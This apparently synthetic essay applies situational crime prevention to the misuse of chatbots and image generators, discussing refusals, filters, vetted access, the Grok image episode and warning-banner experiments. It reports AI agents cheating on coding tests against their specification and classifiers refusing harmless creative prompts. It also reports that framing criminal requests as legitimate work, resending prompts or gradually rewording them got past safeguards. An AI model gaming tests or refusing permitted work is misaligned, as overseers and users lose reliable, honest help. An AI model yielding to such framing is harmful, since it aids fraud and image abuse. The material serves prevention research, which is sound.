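# Situational crime prevention and the misuse of generative AI products

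## Situational crime prevention and how it applies to AI products

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the immediate setting of an offence rather than the offender's character. It aims to make offending harder, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. Examples include steering locks, street lighting and fixed taxi fares. The criminologist Ronald Clarke and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1970s at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, and Clarke presented it under its current name in a 1980 journal article.

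Chatbots and image generators are a new setting for situational crime prevention. Some people ask these products for help with fraud or malicious code, or for sexual images of children. A misuse attempt is any request to an AI product for help with something illegal or seriously harmful, whether or not the product complies. AI companies train their models to decline such requests (a refusal), and they suspend accounts. Some also show a warning message, a text about the law, the harm, the consequences or where to get help. It is less clear whether these measures lead people to give up or only stop one request. The strongest field evidence comes from outside AI, where warnings were shown to people searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on Pornhub, Google Search and the dark web. ChatGPT has used similar warnings since November 2026.

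### Origins at the Home Office

The idea grew out of research on why young people ran away from training schools, which were residential institutions for young offenders. In a 2012 retrospective, Clarke recalls that the schools' surroundings and regimes explained the absconding better than the absconders' personalities and backgrounds did. This went against the criminology of the day. Edwin Sutherland, often described as the father of the discipline, had written in 1947 that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important way a situation affects crime.

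In 1976 Clarke, Pat Mayhew and others published a Home Office report, *Crime as Opportunity*, with two studies. On Manchester buses that ran without a conductor, the upper deck had more than twenty times as many incidents of vandalism as the lower deck, where the driver could keep watch. The other study was about steering column locks. In Germany, where every car had to have one, car theft fell at once and stayed down. In England only new cars had them, and thieves turned to older cars.

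Clarke and Mayhew found a more striking case in suicide. In 1958 domestic gas accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales. Gas producers then changed their production methods to save money, which gradually removed the poisonous carbon monoxide from the supply. By 1977 annual suicides had fallen by 35 per cent, and few people had switched to other methods. Clarke and Mayhew reasoned that if removing one convenient means could change such a grave decision, the same should hold for most crimes.

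The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* quotes Clarke's 1997 definition of situational crime prevention. Under it, measures must aim at "highly specific forms of crime", alter the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and make crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable "as judged by a wide range of offenders". The first condition implies that no single measure will work against AI misuse in general, because a request for a scam letter and a request for CSAM come from different people with different aims. And because the definition depends on offenders' own judgement, a safeguard that users don't know about may block a request without deterring anyone from making one.

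### Rational choice and routine activity

One of the two theories that support situational crime prevention is the rational choice perspective, which Clarke and the criminologist Derek Cornish developed from 1985. It holds that people commit crimes to get something they want, and that they take some account of effort, risk and reward. Offenders need not weigh every option, and the reward may be excitement, revenge or sexual release rather than money. The argument requires only that a small increase in effort or risk would deter some people from offences they would otherwise have committed.

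Cornish and Clarke also distinguish involvement decisions from event decisions. Through involvement decisions, a person comes to accept a type of crime as a way of meeting some need, usually over time and away from the scene. Event decisions concern a particular offence, such as which car to steal, which night to do it, and whether to carry on. Situational measures mostly affect event decisions.

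Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced routine activity theory in a 1979 article. They argued that a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all in the same place at the same time. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to commit it does not. In the decades after the Second World War, American homes filled with portable valuables, and more homes stood empty during the day as more women took paid jobs. A guardian need not be a police officer and can deter crime just by seeming capable. For example, dummy security cameras have deterred offenders who thought they were real.

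In a chat product, the user is the possible offender. The target is usually a third person, such as the intended victim of a fraud or someone whose face will appear in a faked image, and does not know that the request exists. There are no bystanders either, so when someone types a prompt with a harmful aim, only the company that runs the product can act as guardian. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, may have no guardian.

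### The 25 techniques

Clarke listed 12 techniques in 1992 and 16 in 1997. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) extended the list to 25, in five groups of five.

| Increase the effort | Increase the risks | Reduce the rewards | Reduce provocations | Remove excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden targets: steering locks | Extend guardianship: going out in a group at night | Conceal targets: unmarked bullion trucks | Reduce frustration and stress: efficient queues | Set rules: rental agreements |
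| Control access: entry phones | Assist natural surveillance: better street lighting | Remove targets: removable car radios | Avoid disputes: fixed cab fares | Post instructions: "No Parking" signs |
| Screen exits: tickets needed to leave | Reduce anonymity: taxi driver IDs | Identify property: cattle branding | Reduce emotional arousal: bans on racial slurs | Alert conscience: roadside speed displays |
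| Deflect offenders: street closures | Use place managers: two clerks in a shop | Disrupt markets: monitoring pawn shops | Neutralise peer pressure: "It's OK to say No" | Assist compliance: litter bins |
| Control tools and weapons: limits on spray paint sales to juveniles | Strengthen formal surveillance: burglar alarms | Deny benefits: ink tags on clothes | Discourage imitation: rapid repair of vandalism | Control drugs and alcohol: breathalysers in pubs |

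The second column covers the risk of being caught, and the table does not include heavier punishment. The POP Center, a resource on problem-oriented policing at Arizona State University, explains that offenders say in interviews that they worry more about being caught than about the punishment, because they can lower the risk of capture by being careful but can do little about the penalty.

The column on provocations comes from the work of the psychologist Richard Wortley. He noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment set off violence in prisons and pubs. From this he argued that Clarke's techniques only took away opportunities from people already willing to offend, whereas a situation can also make people willing. Wortley called the features that do this precipitators and named four kinds. Prompts, such as seeing other people shoplift, put the idea of offending in someone's head.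 Pressures come from friends, bosses or crowds. Permissions weaken a moral rule ("everyone's on the take"), and provocations cause anger or stress. He drew up a separate table of 16 techniques to control these precipitators.

Cornish and Clarke accepted much of this, but they did not give precipitators equal standing with opportunities. They thought that a single irritation rarely turns an unwilling person into an offender, and that precipitators matter most where people cannot leave, as in prison, or already have a motive. So they merged the two lists. They put most of Wortley's measures against permissions under Clarke's existing heading, "remove excuses", and used many of those against prompts, pressures and provocations to form the new column.

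Wortley's warning that conspicuous controls can themselves provoke people is particularly relevant to chat products. Cornish and Clarke agreed that petty or dictatorial notices may challenge even law-abiding people, and that a sign stating that shoplifting is stealing may bring the offence to mind. A refusal that lectures a user who asked an innocent question carries the same risk.

### One misuse attempt, step by step

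Cornish introduced the idea of a crime script, the sequence of steps an offender has to complete. In his example of joyriding, the thief gathers tools, enters a car park, picks a car, breaks in and drives out. The attempt fails if the car park is shut, a guard notices the thief or the driver comes back.

A misuse attempt has a shorter script. The user opens an account and types a prompt. The model refuses, the user rewords the request, and if that succeeds, the user uses the output. The table below matches product features to the five groups at each step. Few products will have all of these features.

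| Step | Effort | Risk | Reward | Provocations | Excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Age or phone check | Verified identity | Fewer functions for new accounts | Quick, simple sign-up for ordinary users | Rules the user must accept |
| Prompt | Blocks on certain functions, such as editing photos of real people | Notice that the company monitors for abuse | No personal data about possible victims in replies | No public gallery of harmful examples to copy | Warning message on the law and the harm |
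| Refusal | The model withholds help | Notice that the system has recorded the request | No partial answer | Brief, civil wording | A reason, and a lawful alternative |
| Rephrasing | Checks on the whole conversation | Human review, then suspension | Only general information on the topic | A way to appeal against a mistaken refusal | A second, plainer warning |
| Use of the output | Limits on bulk generation | Hidden marks that trace an image to the product | Visible labels that spoil a fake | Removal of harmful output before others copy it | Reminder of the rules at download |

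Refusing a request is a way to increase the effort a crime takes, but on its own it adds very little. A thief who finds a car locked must walk to another one in view of the street, while a refused user stays in the same private window and can try again within seconds, so much depends on what happens when the user rephrases the request. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019), which mapped the groups of techniques onto hacking and malware, uses "adaptation" for offenders who learn of a measure and change their methods to commit the same crime, and "displacement" for a move to another place, method or target. Users can adapt by breaking a fraud into a series of harmless-looking questions. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) built this pattern into their tests in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime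 Scenarios*. To detect it, the trigger, meaning the rule or classifier that decides when a prompt should bring up a warning or a restriction, has to take earlier turns into account.

A refusal can also prevent misuse without changing the user's intentions. Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley argued in 2000 that taking away the means of crime is a separate mechanism of prevention, because it limits what offenders can do, whatever they choose. Their examples include locking up ladders that burglars might borrow. An AI product can be the tool for a crime as well as its target. Refusing a would-be fraudster who cannot write a convincing letter may prevent the fraud, provided that no other tool will write it, even if the same person makes ten more attempts that week. Successful misuse can therefore fall even when attempts do not, and warning messages mainly aim to reduce attempts.

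### Curious users and committed ones

Some people type a harmful request to see what will happen, or on a passing temptation. Others arrive with a plan. Cornish and Clarke drew a similar line between ideal types of offender. Their "anti-social predator" is ready to offend before reaching the scene, has few scruples and knows the trade. Only changes in effort, risk and reward are likely to affect such a person. Their "mundane offender" is a mostly law-abiding person who speeds, pads an expenses claim or pilfers at work, and who needs to be able to excuse it. This readiness is provisional, so a reminder can still undo it at the last moment. (A third type, the "provoked offender", reacts to pressures of the kind Wortley described.)

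On this reasoning, a warning or small obstacle should affect curious users more than committed ones. Curious users are weakly motivated, so a little trouble is enough to deter them. Their conscience can still influence them, and they have probably not prepared another route. Committed users have already settled the moral question and treat the obstacle as a technical problem.

The argument for warnings is weaker for the most serious misuse. Cornish and Clarke's mundane offenders commit acts that many people partly excuse, and requesting CSAM is not comparable to a parking offence. For grave crimes, the theoretical case for warnings rests mostly on beginners, whom Cornish and Clarke thought especially open to such reminders because practical and moral doubts still hold them back. They also cautioned that people who are easily dissuaded may not be the serious or persistent offenders, so a measure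 could deter many people but prevent relatively little harm.

It is hard to establish how much misuse is opportunistic. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024 and found that most relied on easily available functions and needed little technical skill. Those cases are old for this field, and idle requests that came to nothing do not reach the news. Low skill is also a poor sign of weak intent, since many of the people involved wanted to sway opinion, defraud someone or make money. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) likewise concludes that generative AI amplifies existing criminal intent, and that technical fixes will fall short without regulation and changes in how organisations manage risk.

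Research on cybercrime more broadly gives some support to the idea of the curious user. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, describes young people drifting into cybercrime through curiosity, a wish for status and the influence of friends. It urges prevention that targets "environments and decision points" as well as awareness.

### Applications to generative AI

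*Linking artificial intelligence facilitated academic misconduct to existing prevention frameworks* (Birks and Clare, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the techniques to language models. It deals with cheating at university, and starts from the observation that students already cheated and AI gives them a new way to do it. Most students cheat at some point, mostly in minor ways, and more often on take-home exams and unsupervised quizzes than in supervised exams, so they resemble the mundane offender.

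They sorted their proposals by whether they act before, during or after the student does the work. Beforehand, universities would publish clear rules on AI, train students in them, and reduce frustration by offering practice and a choice of topics. While students are writing, software would record copying and editing patterns, a reporting line would take tip-offs, and each student would have to sign a declaration of authenticity. Afterwards, examiners would compare each student's supervised and unsupervised marks and require those with large gaps to defend their work in person.

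One proposal borrows from sport, where anti-doping bodies store athletes' samples and retest them when methods improve. Universities could likewise keep essays, rescan them with later AI detectors, and tell students that they will. Telling students would raise the perceived risk of being caught even if current detectors are poor. Birks and Clare wanted a detector's flag to prompt an inquiry but never to decide its outcome, and they noted that a detector had apparently classified the US Constitution as machine-written.

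Birks and Clare offered hypothetical measures and called for trials of them, so their work does not show that the measures work. The measures also apply to the university, where an examiner can watch the student, and do not change the chatbot.

An article in The Political Quarterly describes "crime harvests", in which offenders exploit a weakness in a new product or service faster than governments can legislate, and discusses generative AI in that context. It favors building security into products and services before launch.

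In late 2026 two papers applied the same theory to the behaviour of the models themselves. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave AI agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the written specification. Borrowing the guardian from routine activity theory, they told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to the files. This notice had no statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for multiple testing. In a later exploratory run they added one sentence stating that the specification takes priority over the tests, and no cheating occurred in any of the 280 episodes. In the terms of the table of techniques, setting a rule worked, while a notice of surveillance showed no reliable effect. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) combines the guardian with the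 "fraud diamond", a model that explains fraud by pressure, opportunity, rationalisation and capability. Both papers study how models respond to cues in their instructions. People have motives and fears that a prompt does not supply, so neither paper is much guide to how a warning affects users.

### The charge that it treats symptoms

Critics scorned *Crime as Opportunity* as simplistic and atheoretical, and its first reviewer predicted that "it won't catch on". Their main complaint was that it ignored the root causes of crime, such as deprivation and upbringing. They argued that if those causes dispose people to offend, blocking one opportunity leaves the disposition unchanged, and people will offend in another way.

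Clarke replies that opportunity is itself a cause, a claim he and Felson also made in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Home Office, 1998). He adopts Ekblom's distinction between near and far causes. An unlocked door contributes to a burglary immediately and through a few traceable steps, while a neglected childhood contributes over many years and through many steps. Near causes are also easier to change. Clarke's evidence includes a comparison of parked cars, which found that a car in a public car park was 225 times as likely to be stolen as one in its owner's garage over the same length of time.

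The reply is strong for burglary and car theft. For AI products, its strength depends on how good the next-best option is, which varies from case to case. People who could no longer use domestic gas for suicide faced more painful or more difficult methods. A user whom one chatbot turns away may find another in a minute, but whether many bother to look has to be tested.

The complaint that the approach assumes calculating offenders is weaker, because the rational choice perspective requires so little calculation. Cornish and Clarke allow that drink, drugs or strong emotion can cut decisions short. Since 1997 Clarke's headings have referred to perceived effort and risk and anticipated rewards, so an offender's mistaken beliefs count too. A more interesting dispute within the field is over guilt and anger. Cornish and Clarke fit them into a framework of costs and benefits, whereas Wortley and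 Tilley hold that moral and emotional influences are causes in their own right. A warning message could work through perceived risk or through conscience, because one reader may respond to the mention of police and another to the reminder that a child suffered. Cornish and Clarke concede that it may be hard to tell which part of a cue a person responded to.

The debate over root causes has since shifted to how much weight they should get. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026), from a British think tank, builds on the situational approach and proposes four modes of prevention: making crime more difficult, strengthening legal deterrence, reducing people's propensity to offend, and promoting social connection. A company that runs a chatbot directly controls how difficult its product is to misuse, and it can affect how likely users think they are to be detected. It can do little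 about trauma, stress and isolation, except when a user shows intent to offend and a message puts them in touch with someone who can help.

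## Making misuse harder and less rewarding

An AI company can make a harmful output harder to get, or it can make the output less valuable to the user. With a chatbot these approaches overlap, because the output is the reward. Refusals, filters, identity checks, usage limits and the removal of features differ mainly in how much work they create for misusers and how much of that work they also impose on everyone else.

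### Refusals

A refused user can reword the request, but resending it unchanged can be enough, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw this in a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. Given the same suspicious question twice, the model refused once, citing the earlier questions in its reasoning as a sign of malicious intent, and the other time gave technical details with a caution about misuse.

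Their study measured how much usable help criminals could get despite such refusals. The team wrote scripts for three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer money. Police and policy experts checked that the scripts resembled real cases. Each script had twelve prompts, two for each of six stages that ran from planning, through contact with the victim, to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The team wrote versions for lone criminals with and without technical skills, and for an organised group. Half of the scripts stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other half presented the same questions as legitimate work. Some runs added ready-made instructions intended to override a model's safeguards. The study covered 14 models and 20,088 evaluations.

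Another AI model graded the replies on two six-point scales. On the actionability scale, 1 meant a refusal, 2 generic information, 3 a draft that needed more work, and 4 material a criminal could use immediately. The information scale compared each reply with what experts thought an ordinary web search would find.

| | All 14 models | The two open-weight models without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with ready-to-use material (actionability 4 or more) | 5.6% | 22.5% |
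| Replies with detailed, hard-to-find guidance (information 4 or more) | 7.5% | 10.7% |

Overall, 88.5 per cent of replies scored 1 or 2 for actionability, so they contained nothing a criminal could use directly, and 67.5 per cent gave no better information than a basic search. The two models in the right-hand column were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material about four times as often as the whole group. The difference from the models with safeguards is larger still, because the whole group's rate of 5.6 per cent includes these two.

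The gap in information is much smaller. Both unsafeguarded models were small, and retraining made them more willing to help without teaching them more about fraud. When the questions looked legitimate, Mistral Medium, a commercial model with its safeguards in place, had the highest predicted score for information. A larger open-weight model without safeguards would probably be both willing to help and more knowledgeable.

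Presenting the questions as legitimate work raised scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information. The effect was greatest for identity theft, where models refused almost everything when the prompts were openly criminal. The ready-made override instructions had no measurable effect, and the supposed skill of the criminal had very little. Getting past a refusal therefore depended more on making the request sound legitimate than on technical knowledge, and even then most models gave little beyond generic information. Companies can tighten refusals only so far, because the disguised prompts were written to sound like those of trainers and researchers, and a model that refused them all would also turn away many real ones.

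The study has several weaknesses. The team fixed every prompt in advance, but a real fraudster would adapt to each refusal. They tested only text, although much AI-related fraud uses faked images and video, and they left out the more sophisticated ways of defeating safeguards. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The grading model agreed with human experts on actionability less closely than the experts agreed with one another.

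### Filters on prompts and outputs

Many products pair the model with classifiers, separate AI systems that check the prompt, the output or both, and block anything in a forbidden category. A misuser then has to get past both the model and the classifiers, which may fail on different requests.

Checking the generated video as well as the text request can make misuse less rewarding. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), researchers had a model reword 366 requests that a text filter had blocked. With up to eight attempts at each, 154 of them (42 per cent) got through. With no further check, the reworded requests led to about 15 harmful frames per video on average, about two thirds fewer than the 46 from their original versions. A second check, on the video itself, cut the average to fewer than 3, although it missed one kind of disturbing imagery entirely.

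How much a filter hinders legitimate users depends on how cautiously the company sets it. Anthropic says the classifiers for one of its models, Claude Fable 5, sort cybersecurity requests into four kinds. They are meant to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that both criminals and professional testers do, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. They are meant to allow benign work, such as fixing bugs. Low-risk work falls between high-risk and benign work, and the classifiers allow much of it but still block a large share. Anthropic calls this zone a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and the company accepts that it will block some harmless ones. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

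Some of those harmless requests had nothing to do with security. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, Fable 5 blocked four creative prompts as dangerous cyber content and blocked them again on several retries. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Retrying got past some of the refusals in the test, but for others the testers had to explain that the content was fictional, so innocent users had to do the same work as a misuser.

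Filters that take earlier turns into account can increase refusals of harmless requests. In *The Violation State* (2026), a chat product refused 116 of 120 image requests in conversations where an earlier request had broken its rules, and none of 40 in control conversations. It refused to draw a coffee cup in all 30 conversations that contained an earlier violation. Requests for text still worked. A user who broke a rule by mistake may not know why the product has stopped producing images.

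Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale, centred on effort, for techniques that defeat its cyber safeguards. A technique scores higher if it works on many tasks, takes little labour or skill to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. But if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have, it gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that came to light in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it then, the rating would have been high, but today every security scanner detects it. Refusals and filters likewise deny a misuser the reward only while it is hard to get elsewhere.

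### Accounts, identity checks and vetted access

After a refusal or filter blocks a request, the user can simply type another, but a banned user needs a new account to try again. OpenAI bans anyone who tries to generate or upload CSAM. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company acknowledged that some banned users open new accounts and said that a team watches for them. Bans do little harm to ordinary users unless the company makes a mistake, but they are weak wherever accounts are free. An identity check makes returning harder because a second account needs a second identity, but it also makes everyone hand over personal documents, including the great majority who have no harmful aim.

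Companies have therefore reserved the strictest checks for their most sensitive functions. Under vetted access, anyone can use the product, but only people whose identity and work the company has checked can use certain capabilities. This suits cybersecurity because the same request may come from an attacker or from a tester hired to find security flaws, and often only the person's identity can distinguish them. For Fable 5, Anthropic said it would block high-risk cyber work until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be legitimate.

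OpenAI launched its programme for vetted users in February 2026. One reason it gave in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) was that its models could by then work alone on complex tasks for hours or days. The programme now has tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a login key stored on a physical device. Anyone without one returns to standard access.

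Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Applicants describe their security work, prove who they are and confirm that they follow security practices the company specifies. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. By default, it keeps members' data to look for misuse. Independent researchers can join only the first tier. Anthropic reviews every applicant for the highest tier together with the US government, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

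Vetted access burdens each legitimate user more than a refusal does, but it affects far fewer people and most of the burden comes only once. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described being blocked by Claude, applying to the programme and getting approval a few days later. The programme was still supposed to stop members from writing ransomware, but Helton found that limit "more of a suggestion". This is one practitioner's experience, possibly from before the new tiers, but it illustrates a general weakness of vetted access. Once someone is approved, much of the protection depends on the company having judged that person correctly. Vetting can also fail if someone steals an approved account, though the physical login keys make that harder.

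In biology the pages of the news record offer a case of users who tried to avoid checks altogether.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic cut off several users whose activity resembled bioweapons research. The users had got around the company's geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, but their efforts to hide helped expose them. Anthropic does not know whether they meant any harm.

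### Usage limits and the restrictions on Grok

A usage limit caps how much one account can produce, so a misuser has to slow down, pay or open more accounts. It does little against harms that need only one output, such as a single faked nude, and a general cap also restricts heavy legitimate users. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends a targeted version that slows or obstructs users whose behaviour shows an intent to exploit children. Removing a feature goes furthest because everyone loses it, but it fails if the same feature is still available elsewhere. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried a paywall and then a partial removal on its chatbot Grok.

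Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. From December 2025, users could ask it there to alter a photo, and the result appeared in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this reduced making and posting a sexualised fake of a real person to one step. Previously, someone had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. The feature was free, with daily limits. Requests to undress women and children surged after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

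X introduced the first restriction on 8 and 9 January, limiting image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A subscription costs money and makes a user less anonymous, and the German broadcaster DW gave the reduced anonymity as xAI's reason. Lawmakers and victims called the step "insulting" and "not effective", Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

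In a second restriction on 14 January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked the generation of images of real people in swimwear or underwear in countries where such images are illegal.

Several groups counted images before or after these changes. Conger, Freedman and Thompson used data from an analytics company for *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They had AI models classify 525,000 images, with manual checks on some. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a researcher's count over 24 hours. The research group AI Forensics sampled images at two points for *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations some weeks later, used an AI model to flag suspect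 ones and checked each of those by hand.

| Period | Restrictions on Grok's X account | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Free, with daily limits | 311,762 images of all kinds (Conger and colleagues) |
| 25 December–1 January | Free, with daily limits | About half of 20,000 sampled images showed people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) |
| 31 December–8 January | Free until 8 January | More than 4.4 million images, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women (Conger and colleagues) |
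| One day in early January | Free, with daily limits | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour (Bloomberg) |
| 13–14 January | Subscribers only; second restriction announced on the 14th | Fewer than 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) |
| 19 February–27 March | Subscribers only, with the block on revealing edits | 3.05% of 50,041 image conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person on request (Fontana and colleagues) |

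The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the peak total higher. From a sample of 20,000 images, it estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell by at least four fifths in about two weeks, mostly before or just as X announced the second restriction. Conger and colleagues also report that the paywall greatly reduced the number of images. This suggests that having to pay deterred many people, though X may also have tightened its filters without saying so, and the craze may have been fading. None of these analyses had a comparison group. Fontana and colleagues found a share of 3 per cent, but they counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, so their figure is not comparable with those from AI Forensics. They also had no data from before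 the restrictions.

After 14 January, Grok mostly did not act on requests for bikinis, but it still produced sexualised images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and TechSpot (2026) relayed reports that the block was easy to get round. Most of the cases that Fontana and colleagues found involved gradual changes to clothing, pose or setting, each of which may look harmless on its own. The restrictions did not cover Grok's website or app, where AI Forensics still found far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity. The measures also affected some legitimate uses, because non-subscribers lost an image tool and the block on revealing edits covered people altering pictures of themselves. In 57 of the 1,526 cases in February and March, the user claimed to be the person in the photo.

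### Who gives up when rewording takes seconds

Curious users should be the first to give up after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, directly measured what people do after a refusal, using logs of real conversations with 15 models from 2023 to 2025. Because models' replies vary randomly, a model sometimes refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared whether the two users sent another message. This separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request, since people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway.

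Kireyev could make precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Kireyev treats a drop in further messages as a problem for companies that want to keep their customers, but if the request was harmful, the drop is a sign of deterrence.

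Judging by Kireyev's counts, users wrote again in only about 14 per cent of refused conversations. Of their non-empty messages after a refusal, 58 per cent repeated or reworded the request. A further 20 per cent escalated, for instance by threatening or trying to manipulate the model, compared with 6.5 per cent of messages after a normal answer. Only about 10 per cent changed the subject. In roughly one refused conversation in ten, the user's next message was another attempt at the same thing.

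That figure is probably too low for determined misusers. The study looked only at the next message in the same conversation, so it missed users who tried again in a new one. Kireyev also matched refused prompts with similar ones that the model had answered, and in the three largest groups 77 to 84 per cent of the pairs came from the same internet address. Many users had therefore sent much the same prompt in more than one conversation, although the published figures do not show which came first. The sample also included anything with even a slight moderation score, so many of the refused requests were probably not misuse attempts. However, the users were largely enthusiasts and testers, who may be more persistent than most people.

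Among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimated effect was reversed, and refusals seemed to lead to more messages, though the result was not statistically significant. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who tried to get past refusals. Often they just had the model try again, and it often then produced what it had refused.

The Grok cases show a similar concentration. The 1,526 sexualised images came from 839 users, most of whom appeared only once. The 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 per cent. Image generation was by then open only to subscribers, which had presumably already kept out many casual users. Account limits or bans would probably reduce misuse by the remaining users more than another small obstacle would.

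A user who leaves a conversation has not necessarily given up. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, one participant switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused to help. That person had no harmful aim, but switching would have been just as easy for someone who did.

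## Raising the perceived risk of being caught

A user whose request is refused loses a few seconds and has little reason to think anyone else will learn of it. Measures that raise the perceived risk of being caught try to change this by leading people to expect that someone will notice an offence and act on it.

### Certainty, severity and restrictive deterrence

Deterrence means that fear of punishment keeps a person from offending. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, trace the idea to Cesare Beccaria, who argued in 1764 that people will not commit a crime that costs them more than it brings. The economist Gary Becker revived it in 1968 by analysing crime like any other economic choice. In its simplest form, a person offends when

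*g* > *p* × *c*

where *g* is the expected gain, *p* is the chance of punishment and *c* is how much the punishment would hurt. Criminologists call *p* certainty and *c* severity.

Interviews with offenders suggest that they give more weight to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. A 1 in 10 chance of a £1,000 fine would therefore probably deter them more than a 1 in 100 chance of a £10,000 fine, although the expected fine is the same. An AI company can raise the perceived risk of being caught by detecting more misuse and telling users that it does, but it cannot lengthen prison terms.

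Offenders act on their own estimate of *p*, so a message can deter them even if the police make no extra arrests. It may inform people that an act is a crime, that someone is watching, or that a visit they thought anonymous has left a record. Howell and colleagues cite research suggesting that many hackers did not know the laws on computer crime, and a penalty cannot deter people who don't know it exists. The effect lasts only while people believe the message. If they ignore a warning and nothing happens to them, their estimate of the risk is likely to fall again.

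Warnings in the physical world have a mixed record. In the studies Howell and colleagues review, warnings reduced unsafe driving, tax evasion and open drug dealing but had no effect on prostitution. Warnings about pickpocketing seemed to make matters worse, perhaps because they advertised the crime.

Deterrence can also be partial. In 1975, the criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished between absolute deterrence, in which someone gives up a crime entirely, and restrictive deterrence, in which someone keeps offending, but less often or more carefully, to avoid punishment. Car thieves, for example, may choose models that attract less attention.

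A user of a chat product who makes five harmful requests after a warning, instead of fifty, has probably done less harm. Another user may open a new account and disguise the requests as research, which does as much harm as before and is harder to spot. The company's count of flagged prompts would fall in both cases.

### Warning banners on decoy servers

Criminologists have tested warnings on hackers through honeypot experiments, which use a fake site or server to observe how people behave when they think it is real. The best known is by Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*. For about two months in 2011, they ran decoy computers at 80 internet addresses belonging to a large American university. Each computer rejected a set number of password guesses and then let the intruder in. Some computers, chosen at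 random, then displayed a warning that unauthorised use could lead to civil or criminal penalties, that the university monitored the system, and that it might pass evidence to the police.

Intruders broke into 86 computers, 42 of which had the banner, and made 971 visits in all. The banner shortened their visits, but it did not make them leave at once, and they came back just as often. During a first visit, intruders left computers with the banner at more than twice the rate at which they left the others. The researchers took this as a sign of restrictive deterrence.

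Later experiments found less effect from the banners. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, rated them "Ineffective" after reviewing the 2011 experiment and two follow-ups, by Wilson and colleagues (2015) and Testa and colleagues (2017). Howell and colleagues then tested three different banners on a university network in China: a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat.

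| Experiment | Break-ins | What the banner changed | What it did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues, 2011 | 86 computers | Visits were shorter | Immediate exits and return visits |
| Testa and colleagues, 2011–12 | 502 computers | Nothing significant overall | Whether intruders looked through folders or changed file permissions |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2013 | 660 computers | Nothing significant overall | Return visits, and whether intruders typed any commands on the first visit |
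| Howell and colleagues, China | 1,548 break-ins, of which they analysed 478 | One of 36 comparisons was significant | How soon intruders checked whether anyone was watching |

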